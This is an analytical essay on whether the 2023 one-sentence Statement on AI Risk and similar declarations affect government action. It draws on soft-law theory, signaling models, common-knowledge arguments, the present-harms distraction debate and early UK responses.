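# Do One-Line Statements on AI Risk Change What Governments Do?

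## What a one-line statement is and how to tell whether it had an effect

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence about artificial intelligence (AI) that researchers, engineers and company heads signed in May 2023. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", together with dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers at launch.

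In the statement, "mitigating" has no subject, so the duty could fall on governments, the United Nations or the very companies whose heads signed it. The statement also doesn't specify an action. A ban on large models, a licensing scheme, a research grant and a conference would all be mitigation of a sort. It sets no deadline or budget, and gives no one the job of checking. The German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) made much the same criticism on the day the statement came out, complaining that the signers had not explained how severe the risks were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible. The complaint about severity is a little unfair, since the statement mentions extinction. The word "priority" is also vague, because giving one thing priority normally means giving something else less, and the signers did not name anything that should get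 less.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the organisation behind the statement, went further in the press release. He wanted guardrails, new institutions and as much effort as countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. But the signers had signed only the one-sentence statement.

A one-line statement is a public declaration of a sentence or so that names a concern or a priority without specifying who must do what. Scientists and heads of government issued such statements about nuclear war long before anyone issued them about AI. People have long disputed whether statements that are so easy to sign can change what a government does, and nobody can settle the dispute without first defining what would count as a change.

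### Statements, declarations, soft law and treaties

Who signs a statement matters first. The signers of an expert statement hold no public office, and at most they run AI laboratories. They can inform or embarrass a government, but they cannot commit it to anything. A joint declaration is signed by governments, which at least control the ministries that would have to act.

That does not make a declaration binding. Department of Justice Canada defines one as "generally" a non-binding written instrument that sets out international principles and may have political or moral force. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* says governments often choose the word "declaration" deliberately, to show that they are stating aspirations rather than taking on obligations, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Some declarations are binding, though. The Joint Declaration of 1984 between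 Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, which is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Whether a declaration is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties.

Soft law lies between a bare statement and a treaty. The most useful definition for judging governments is written international commitments that are not legally binding. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also counts technical standards and certification programmes as soft law. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) applies the term to any arrangement with weak obligation, vague terms or little outside authority to apply it, so even a binding treaty can be soft law.

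AI governance has produced much soft law and very little hard law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the declarations from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 as soft law. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, have endorsed the most recent declaration, issued in New Delhi in February 2026. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that eighteen countries and the European Union have signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which will be the first binding treaty in the field once ratification is complete.

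*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international texts more finely than the soft/hard division does, using three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it. A text can be high on one dimension and low on another. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer bound its parties, but mostly in general terms and exhortations; the Montreal Protocol added exact rules two years later. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The 2023 statement scores zero on all three dimensions, but those scores describe only its form. Compliance was deliberately left out of the definition of legalization, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether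 legal form improves compliance.

For practical effect, the more useful contrast is between a one-line statement and an operational commitment, which is a promise that specifies who will do what, by when, with what money, and who will check. This distinction does not depend on legal status, since a treaty that only urges action may contain no operational commitment, and a voluntary pledge may come close to being one. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) mentions alongside the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Those commitments are not law, but an outsider can at least compare what each company promised with what it did.

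Researchers at the University of Toronto have had to draw this line in practice, since they have scored the promises of G7 summits every year since 1996. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), they count a sentence in a communiqué as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future, and only if the leaders bind themselves rather than someone else. Coders leave out sentences that only name a priority, which the manual describes as "direction setting, not decision making". So if the seven heads of government had issued the 2023 sentence word for word, the coders would not have counted it. Even this standard is lower than the one for an operational commitment. The coders count a pledge to import less energy through conservation and alternative sources as two commitments, although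 it includes no date, budget or inspector.

Firmer wording seems to go with better compliance. John Kirton, who wrote the relevant part of the manual, sorted twenty promises from the 2025 Kananaskis summit by their verbs. Twelve promised more than before ("adopt", "build"), and average compliance with those was 78%. He gives 35% for the eight that promised no more than before ("reaffirm", "continue"), but his formula halves the scores of these weaker promises before averaging. Overall compliance with the twenty was 75%, so the weaker eight must have averaged about 70%, some eight points below the others. At the 1996 Lyon summit the gap was wider, 78% against 60%. The reason may be that governments use firm verbs for things they already mean to do.

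### Five steps from words to conduct

The effects of a statement can be anything from a day of headlines to a change in how companies build their systems. A scale of five steps keeps these apart:

1. Public attention: the press reports the statement, and people who had not thought about the matter begin to discuss it.
2. A place on the official agenda: a minister gives a speech about it, a legislature holds a hearing, or a summit takes it up.
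3. A new institution or negotiation: some body receives a mandate and staff, or governments start to bargain over a text.
4. A binding rule or a budget: a legislature passes a law, states ratify a treaty, or a treasury sets money aside.
5. Changed conduct: companies or governments do something different with AI itself, such as holding back a model that they would otherwise have released.

Professional evaluators of advocacy draw similar distinctions. In *ROMA*, a guide from the Overseas Development Institute in London, Young, Shaxson and colleagues separate nine outcomes of policy work, including changes in public opinion, the policy agenda, the language officials use, the content of policy (such as laws and budgets) and the behaviour of those who carry it out. The Toronto researchers rank government action in a similar way, with a verbal reaffirmation at the bottom, then an internal review,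 then money, then new programmes and legislation.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. A company can change its conduct with no law in force, and a ministry can open an office for a danger the public has never heard of. Each step also doesn't have to be more legally binding than the last. The UN, for example, reached step 3 without a treaty. In the non-binding Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states promised a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, and the General Assembly established both by resolution in August 2025.

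The signers of the 2023 statement presumably care most about lowering the chance of extinction. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the scale ends with conduct, at step 5.

How far up the steps a statement should get depends partly on what its organisers wanted. In the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in public without being seen as unreasonable, and to open up discussion. The preamble that DW quoted adds the aim of creating common knowledge, so that people who worried about the risk would know how many others did too. These are aims for step 1, with some hope of step 2, and the statement could achieve them without any new law. Hendrycks's comparison with the effort against nuclear war sets a much higher standard, which would require steps 4 and 5.

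### Four tests of attribution

Placing an event on the scale does not show that the statement caused it. Suppose forty doctors in a seaside town publish a one-sentence statement in March saying that preventing drowning should be a town priority, and in June there are lifeguards on the beach. The council minutes show that the councillors voted for the lifeguards in January, after their insurer threatened to double the premium, so the statement played no part in the decision.

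Mahoney says that testing a hypothesis about a single case means establishing three things: that the first event took place, that the second did, and that the first caused the second. The dates of the doctors' letter and the lifeguards' arrival establish only the first two. Establishing the third, called attribution, means showing that a later action happened because of the statement and would not have happened otherwise. Four questions help with this, though some give much stronger evidence than others.

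A statement can only have caused a government action if the decision to act came after it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) calls this type of test a hoop test. Failing it rules out an explanation, but passing it does not prove the explanation right. The test should use the date of the decision, not the announcement. For a law or a new agency, finding that date often means going back to drafts and budget requests from many months before the announcement.

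Uptake is the traceable use of a statement's words or demands in a later speech, law, budget or institution. Its weight as evidence depends on how unusual the words are. "AI safety" in a minister's speech proves nothing, because the phrase is common. But if the speech mentions extinction, pandemics and nuclear war together, in the same construction as the statement, that is hard to explain unless the speechwriter had the statement to hand. At its best, uptake comes close to what Collier calls a smoking gun, which is evidence that confirms an explanation when it is found and weakens it only somewhat when it is not. However, uptake confirms only that someone read the statement and found it useful, since officials can borrow a sentence to justify a decision they had already made. It is therefore strong evidence for step 2 and much weaker evidence for steps 4 and 5.

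The third kind of evidence is testimony from the people involved about whether the statement had an effect. Hopkins, in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, warns from her work as an evaluator that some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders, so their silence is weak evidence that a statement had no effect. Other politicians may give a statement too much credit because they enjoy being seen to listen to famous scientists. Testimony is still worth using. In On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025), a consultant who calls attribution "a mirage" still argues that when varied and well-informed insiders agree that a change depended on some organisation, their agreement is evidence of impact. That seems right, provided the insiders have little to gain from the story. An official who describes changing her mind, and names the meeting where it happened, is better evidence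 than many organisers recalling their own success.

The fourth question, whether there was a rival cause, usually weakens the case for a statement's effect the most. DW reported that the 2023 statement's release coincided with a meeting in Sweden between American and European officials, where AI regulation was already a likely topic, and that the European Union was already working on an AI law. Whatever those officials said about AI that week came after the statement, but they might well have said it anyway. A rival cause doesn't always mean that the statement had no effect, however. In a 2019 note to his article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with the point that competing explanations are not always mutually exclusive. If the insurer's threat had arrived in April, it might have given the council a motive to act, while the doctors' letter secured the votes.

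These questions will rarely yield proof, because no one can rerun 2023 without the sentence. Hopkins describes a more modest goal, which is to give a credible account, backed by evidence, of the part one actor played among many. The Toronto scores do not meet even that goal. They show whether the promised thing happened but not what caused it, because coders may give a government credit for fulfilling a promise by chance.

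Reaching one step also doesn't guarantee reaching the next, even near the top of the scale. Most Latin American states ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a binding treaty (step 4). Ecuador then created an agency to coordinate its policies for children and young people, but in Argentina, as Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito recount, fifteen years passed before the state went beyond formal ratification. If a binding treaty can go that long without changing what a government does, so can a statement that has led to a summit or an institute (steps 2 and 3).

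This is why "did it have any practical effect?" has no single yes-or-no answer. Two people who agree on all the facts can answer differently, one saying yes because a prime minister repeated the statement's words and the other saying no because a laboratory trained its next model on schedule.

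## The arguments that such statements are empty and the arguments that they matter

Critics of one-line statements tend to ask whether a government that signs later passes a law or spends money (step 4). Defenders tend to point to what officials and researchers became willing to say in public (steps 1 and 2).

### Cheap talk and common knowledge

A common complaint is that signing a one-line statement requires no sacrifice. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it takes nothing from the sender and commits them to nothing, and such a signature comes close to that. A minister can sign without changing the ministry's budget. If every minister can do so, whatever they intend, a signature is weak evidence of their intentions and gives little reason to expect steps 3, 4 or 5.

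Cheap talk can carry information, though. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the message can be more informative the closer their interests are. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if both parties want exactly the same thing, but the receiver has no reason to listen if one party's gain is the other's loss.

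So it matters who signs. A retired professor who fears that AI could kill everyone has much the same interests as the public, since both want to survive. But a government that plans to do nothing about AI still gains by looking concerned, so its interests conflict with those of anyone trying to find out which governments are serious.

Suppose there are 200 governments, of which 60 (30%) are committed to acting on AI risk, and outsiders can't tell which. Signing a statement requires nothing of them, so 95% of the committed governments sign and so do 85% of the rest. That makes 57 committed signers and 119 uncommitted ones. An outsider who sees that a government has signed should raise her estimate of the chance that the government is committed from 30% to about 32% (57 in 176).

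Now suppose that signing has a price, because the text obliges each signer to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. This time 60% of the committed governments sign and only 10% of the rest, which makes 36 and 14. The chance that a signer is committed rises to 36 in 50, or 72%. Both results come from one rule:

odds after seeing a signature = odds before × (share of the committed who sign ÷ share of the rest who sign)

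Before a government signs, the odds that it is committed are 3 to 7 in both cases. Signing the free statement multiplies those odds by 1.12, and signing the costly one multiplies them by 6. The strength of the evidence depends on this ratio, not on the size of the cost, so the cost has to fall harder on governments that don't mean it. If tiresome paperwork cut signing to 19% among committed governments and 17% among the rest, a signature would still imply only a 32% chance that the government was committed.

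Demanding more of signers also has a drawback, because the demanding text attracts 50 signers instead of 176 and loses 24 governments that are committed. With the text that demands nothing, a refusal is more informative than a signature, since only 3 of the 24 governments that refuse are committed (12.5%). By the same reasoning, if nearly every company head had the chance to sign the 2023 list, the absence of any Meta leader may be better evidence about Meta than a signature is about any other company. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

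A costly signal is a message that only a committed sender would find worth its cost. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) argued that leaders can send one by sinking costs, for example by mobilising troops, or by tying their hands with a public commitment that their voters will punish them for abandoning. In his model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added costs that the sender pays later in instalments and costs that the sender pays at once but can partly recover. In his experiments all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, but only the recoverable kind did so when they were low.

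CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four mechanisms to AI in October 2023. It counts unilateral policy statements and public promises to test models as ways of tying hands, so a public statement can in principle be a costly signal. But voters or journalists can punish a broken promise only if they can tell it is broken, and it is hard to think of anything a signer of the 2023 statement could do that would plainly break it. Hinton's resignation from Google in May 2023 was a costlier signal than his signature later that month. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) says he left mainly so that he could criticise the company freely.

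Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives cheap talk more credit. In his model, a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm. If it comes to see the other state as hostile, it may find new allies, build arms or strike first. Under these conditions, even costless diplomatic statements can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions, presumably because threats are risky to make. It's difficult to see how this applies to statements on AI risk, since no government will rearm because a neighbour has expressed concern about extinction.

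Defenders of one-line statements also reply that the signature was meant to make it easier for other people to speak, not to prove what the signer would do. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* begins with the difficulty people have in voicing concerns about the most severe risks. A public list can help by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing and knows that everyone else knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each already know that their instructor will be late. When someone announces it to the whole class, they learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know.

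Chwe argues in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998) that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others will. He uses this to explain mass ceremonies and why companies choose popular, expensive television shows to advertise products that people like to use together. The economics blog Conversable Economist summarises a related account of sudden social change by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019). In his account, many people hide their real opinions, and they differ in how many others must speak before they will.

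Suppose ten officials in one ministry all privately worry about extinction from AI. The first will say so once one other person has, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth. Nobody speaks, because each is waiting for someone else. If an outsider speaks, the first official joins in, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the second official needs three people instead of two, the chain stops after the first. The same statement could therefore have a large effect in one ministry and almost none in another, for reasons outsiders couldn't see.

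A field experiment by the researcher Arias, which Chwe describes on the website of CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, gives some support for this. It tested a soap opera meant to change attitudes to violence against women. People who listened at home on a CD player did not change their attitudes significantly, but attitudes did change when people heard the same programme over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. These listeners, unlike those at home, knew that their neighbours had heard it too. This is good evidence for an effect at step 1, at least among villagers.

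In *Threshold Disclosure*, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) studied the fear of speaking alone by having people at the University of California, Berkeley vote on a divisive question about women's sports. When the votes were public, abstention nearly doubled and support for the stigmatised option fell. Both distortions disappeared when each voter could choose a threshold that determined whether and when their vote became public, and a third of the votes still became public. An organiser who gathers names privately and publishes them all at once gives signers some of the same protection. The experiment also gives a reason for caution about long lists of signers, because if social pressure can keep people from voting for what they believe, it can presumably also get them to sign what they don't believe once the opinion has become respectable.

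The common-knowledge reply is convincing for steps 1 and 2, but it does little to answer the cheap-talk complaint, which was about the later steps. People also need a specific action to coordinate on. Those who learn that all their neighbours want to protest must still know which square to go to. The 2023 statement showed worried people that others shared their worry, but it named no law or treaty that they could all support.

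### Vague words and broad coalitions

Bicheno (2023), in *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing ‘risk of extinction’*, found the statement's sentiment hard to argue with but couldn't see what anyone was supposed to do about it. He asked whether "mitigating" the risk meant trying to make extinction a bit less likely. He allowed that the statement would serve some small purpose if it revived public debate.

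The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often give a worried public reassuring words and gestures while well-organised interests get the money and the favourable rulings, and that people stop pressing once they feel reassured. If he was right, a vague declaration can be worse than nothing, because it reduces the public demand that might have produced a law (step 4). A word as loose as "priority" suits this kind of reassurance, since any government can claim to be honouring it.

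Edelman's theory fits some statements better than others. A declaration by heads of government that they are treating AI as a priority could well calm people. The 2023 statement seems unlikely to have that effect, because several of its signers were warning that products like their own might kill everyone.

The argument for vagueness is that it brings in people who would never agree on details. The signers of the 2023 statement include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the congressman Ted Lieu, several researchers at Chinese institutions and the chief of research of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. These people probably could not draft a bill together. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* described the statement's brevity as a way to show common concern even among people who disagreed about what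 the risks were.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a more specific statement, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). A concrete demand can therefore attract many signatures, but it does affect who signs. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, though all three signed the one-sentence statement two months later.

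Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorised" because people reach them without settling everything that bears on them. People can accept a principle and disagree about what it entails. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes his example that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. People can also agree on a result and leave open the deep reasons for it, as judges do when they reach the same verdict by different philosophies. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) mainly recommends agreement on results. He says that people who disagree about an abstraction should move to something more particular.

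The 2023 statement leaves out both the reasons for concern about AI and what anyone should do about it. Leaving out the reasons lets a signer who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus join one who fears that an AI system will escape human control. Sunstein recommends this kind of omission, but his theory gives much less support for leaving out what to do.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy. They thought researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about advanced AI could support the same policies for different reasons, for instance on military AI or disinformation. They argue that such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Their main historical model is the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists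 largely agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

The two authors also warn against the kind of statement that the Center for AI Safety published two years later. If people agree only on vague principles, they say, the result may be "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", in which the parties stop debating their differences and still get no policy. They add that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody knows in advance which practical question will split the group. This suggests that vagueness helps a statement reach step 2 but causes problems at steps 3 and 4. Somebody eventually has to propose a licensing rule or a limit on training, and some of the signers will oppose it.

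### Words in place of action and words that bind later

A government under pressure has to show that it has done something, and signing a declaration is about the easiest thing it can do. Officials may then count the matter as dealt with and move on, so that the statement replaces the law or the budget (step 4) it was supposed to bring about. This is plausible but very hard to test, because one would have to know what the same government would have done under the same pressure with nothing to sign. We would expect a long gap between commitment and action, like the one after Argentina ratified the children's rights convention, whether the commitment had replaced action or the government had never cared.

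Defenders answer that a statement can have effects long after it is signed. One version of this defense draws on John Kingdon, who argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. Policy changes when someone joins them during a policy window, a short period when an election or a crisis has made officials receptive. Successful advocates have usually had their proposal ready for years. A one-line statement can bring a problem to officials' notice (step 2), but it does not contain the draft they need when the window opens.

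In Kingdon's terms, OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the 2023 statement, may have opened the window by itself. But Stix and Maas had argued before either event that the opportunity to shape AI policy would close as people settled on ways of framing the problem. If so, getting people to use the word "extinction" early may have had some value even without a policy proposal.

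Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) describes how public statements can constrain those who make them. For decades the members of the European Community had said that it was open to all European democracies, which required nothing of them while half the continent was under communist rule. After 1989 the new democracies of eastern Europe asked to join. Some members expected to lose farm subsidies and regional aid, but they were embarrassed to publicly oppose a principle they had professed for so long, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. A speaker adopts a principle for the sake of reputation, someone else derives a concrete demand from it, and the speaker must then comply or look like a hypocrite. CSET notes a similar danger for the United States, whose statements about democratic AI could expose it to charges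 of hypocrisy.

The best-known case is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and accepted non-binding passages on human rights in return. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group in 1976 to monitor compliance, and the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 appealed to the same commitments. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), Daniel Thomas argues that these groups and their Western supporters helped to bring down communist rule. How much they contributed is open to dispute, since the Soviet economy was also failing. The authorities also imprisoned many of the monitors in the years just after the signing. If the Final Act did change conduct (step 5), it took more than a decade.

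These cases complicate the argument about cheap talk. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways institutions might influence states: by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. The Final Act was a poor signal, because Moscow signed it without meaning to honour the human rights passages. Yet it became something of a commitment once other people started to use it. Statements are most likely to bind insincere signers in this way when those signers don't expect it. If governments learned to expect it, fewer insincere ones would sign, and a signature would be better evidence of sincerity.

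Soft law can also harden into treaties. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and two binding covenants in 1966, which came into force ten years later. From 1989 two UN agencies ran a voluntary procedure for warning countries about imports of hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made it binding. People remember these examples because the soft law became binding, so they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

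They also started from much fuller texts. The Universal Declaration has thirty articles, and the chemicals procedure set out who had to notify whom. The Helsinki text was specific enough for a dissident to point to a violation. Governments had signed it, and it provided for a further meeting, in Belgrade in 1977, where others could complain. The 2023 statement had none of these features. It could still embarrass a company head who signed it and then lobbied against safety rules, or a prime minister who repeated its words and then cut the safety budget. But someone outside would have to turn the sentence into a demand, as the dissidents did with the Helsinki text and the eastern European governments did in Brussels.

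### Industry interests and present harms

The most heated objection is that talk of extinction does damage. In June 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called it a diversion by the same people who had invested in AI companies, as Swoboda and colleagues recount. A *Nature* editorial that month urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded directly to the 2023 statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to accumulate wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who signed were very well placed to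 do so.

Critics make two charges, and one can be true without the other. The first is that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. Bristow and colleagues list ways it might. It might make the product sound powerful, which pleases investors and potential hires, and let executives present themselves as the only people who can help. It might also lead to rules so burdensome that only large companies can comply, and let a company call for regulation of future systems while avoiding regulation of the ones it sells now. The last two are compatible, since a strict rule that covered only enormous future models would do both. Bristow and colleagues add that academics who sincerely discuss the risk can accidentally promote corporate interests.

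All this is a good reason to discount the company heads' signatures, and their companies' later actions are better evidence of what they meant. But it is not a reason to think the risk is small, because people can profit from warning about a danger that is real. The charge is also weaker against signers who have nothing to sell.

The second charge is that attention to extinction distracts from bias, surveillance, fraud and other harms that AI already causes. Dan Hendrycks replied when the statement came out that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "yes/and", not "either/or". The statement's preamble does mention a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks. Price makes a similar case and adds a principle of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That seems right, but he accepts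 that time and money are limited, and the principle does not show how a funder should divide a grant between a discrimination case today and a catastrophe that may never come.

Swoboda and colleagues examined whether talk of extinction had distracted governments and companies from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but they concede that there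 may be some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data may be a high priority for someone worried about present harms and nearly useless to someone worried about extinction. Their examples show that present harms still got attention, but cannot show how much more they would have got without the talk of extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how the public responds to news about AI in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control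 group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants in the first study then rated only whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. The researchers realised that this question combined how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the second study asked about likelihood and impact separately, and the third asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests.

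| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | not reported | not reported | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
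| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 1–10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 1–10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harm rose in six of the seven comparisons, though only one rise was significant after the correction. Those ratings would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

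The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, where readers of the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. After correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The correction was needed because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and about three of those would pass an uncorrected test by chance. The third study was larger and found no such drop, but it recruited only Americans. Half of the second study's participants were British, so the third study doesn't rule out an effect confined to Britain. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

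The experiments measure public opinion (step 1), while the more serious version of the distraction charge concerns what legislatures discuss and what treasuries fund (steps 2 to 4). A participant can rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten, but an agency with money for only one new team has to choose between them. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a much weaker influence than years of lobbying, conferences and grants. Testing the charge against institutions would require comparing how much money, staff and committee time went to present harms before and after the spring of 2023, and estimating how much would have gone to them anyway.

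## The 2023 sentence on extinction risk and the governments that quoted it

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. He later told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. In April 2023, in *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) asked why more experts were not speaking up. He opened with a recent White House briefing at which the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth.

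Krueger proposed one sentence instead of a letter in the hope of broader agreement. Almost anyone can find something to object to in a letter of several paragraphs, and researchers who were nervous about the subject would have welcomed a reason not to sign. The Center for AI Safety collected the names and confirmed each one by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution given that the Future of Life Institute's letter had briefly carried forged signatures two months earlier.

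More than a hundred professors of AI signed. So did three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Officials could hardly dismiss the warning by saying that these people didn't understand the technology. The organisers also recruited professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, as well as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Their signatures lent some support to the comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, which computer scientists were not well placed to make on their own.

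A few signers were current or former public officials, including Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, but neither could commit a major power to anything. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. The list therefore showed that many leading researchers were worried, but not that the field agreed.

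### The letter that asked for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 is a useful comparison because it made a specific demand: a six-month pause, with a government-imposed moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it that month (Goudarzi, 2023). When the six months ended in September, no major laboratory had announced a pause. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Two of xAI's co-founders are listed as signers of the May sentence.

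A prime minister later quoted the sentence, and no government imposed the moratorium the letter called for, but this doesn't show that vague statements work better than specific ones. The two texts also differed in who signed them and when they came out, and the letter may have made the sentence easier to sign. The letter's failure was also easier to see, because it asked for something by a certain date and the sentence did not.

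The letter also had some effect. On 17 April a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law replied with a letter of their own. They thought parts of the original too alarmist, but they accepted its main message and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit on AI. Nobody met the original letter's demand, but it had helped prompt a different, easier one six weeks before the sentence appeared.

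### From a taskforce to a summit

The British government had plans for AI before the sentence on extinction risk was published. In March 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement. The announcement's main themes were growth, national capability and Britain's position as a "science and technology superpower", and nobody quoted in it mentioned extinction. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised that the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but the reason she gave was that people and businesses would then adopt AI with confidence.

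A month later, the vocabulary had changed. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak also told them that AI safety would increasingly be an international matter, as the G7 had agreed, and that Britain was well placed to lead discussion of guardrails. The account does not identify who raised existential threats.

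The Center for AI Safety published the sentence six days later, on Tuesday 30 May, and Sunak responded the same day. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he said people would be worried by the reports and he wanted them to know that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". He cited the meeting he had held the week before as evidence.

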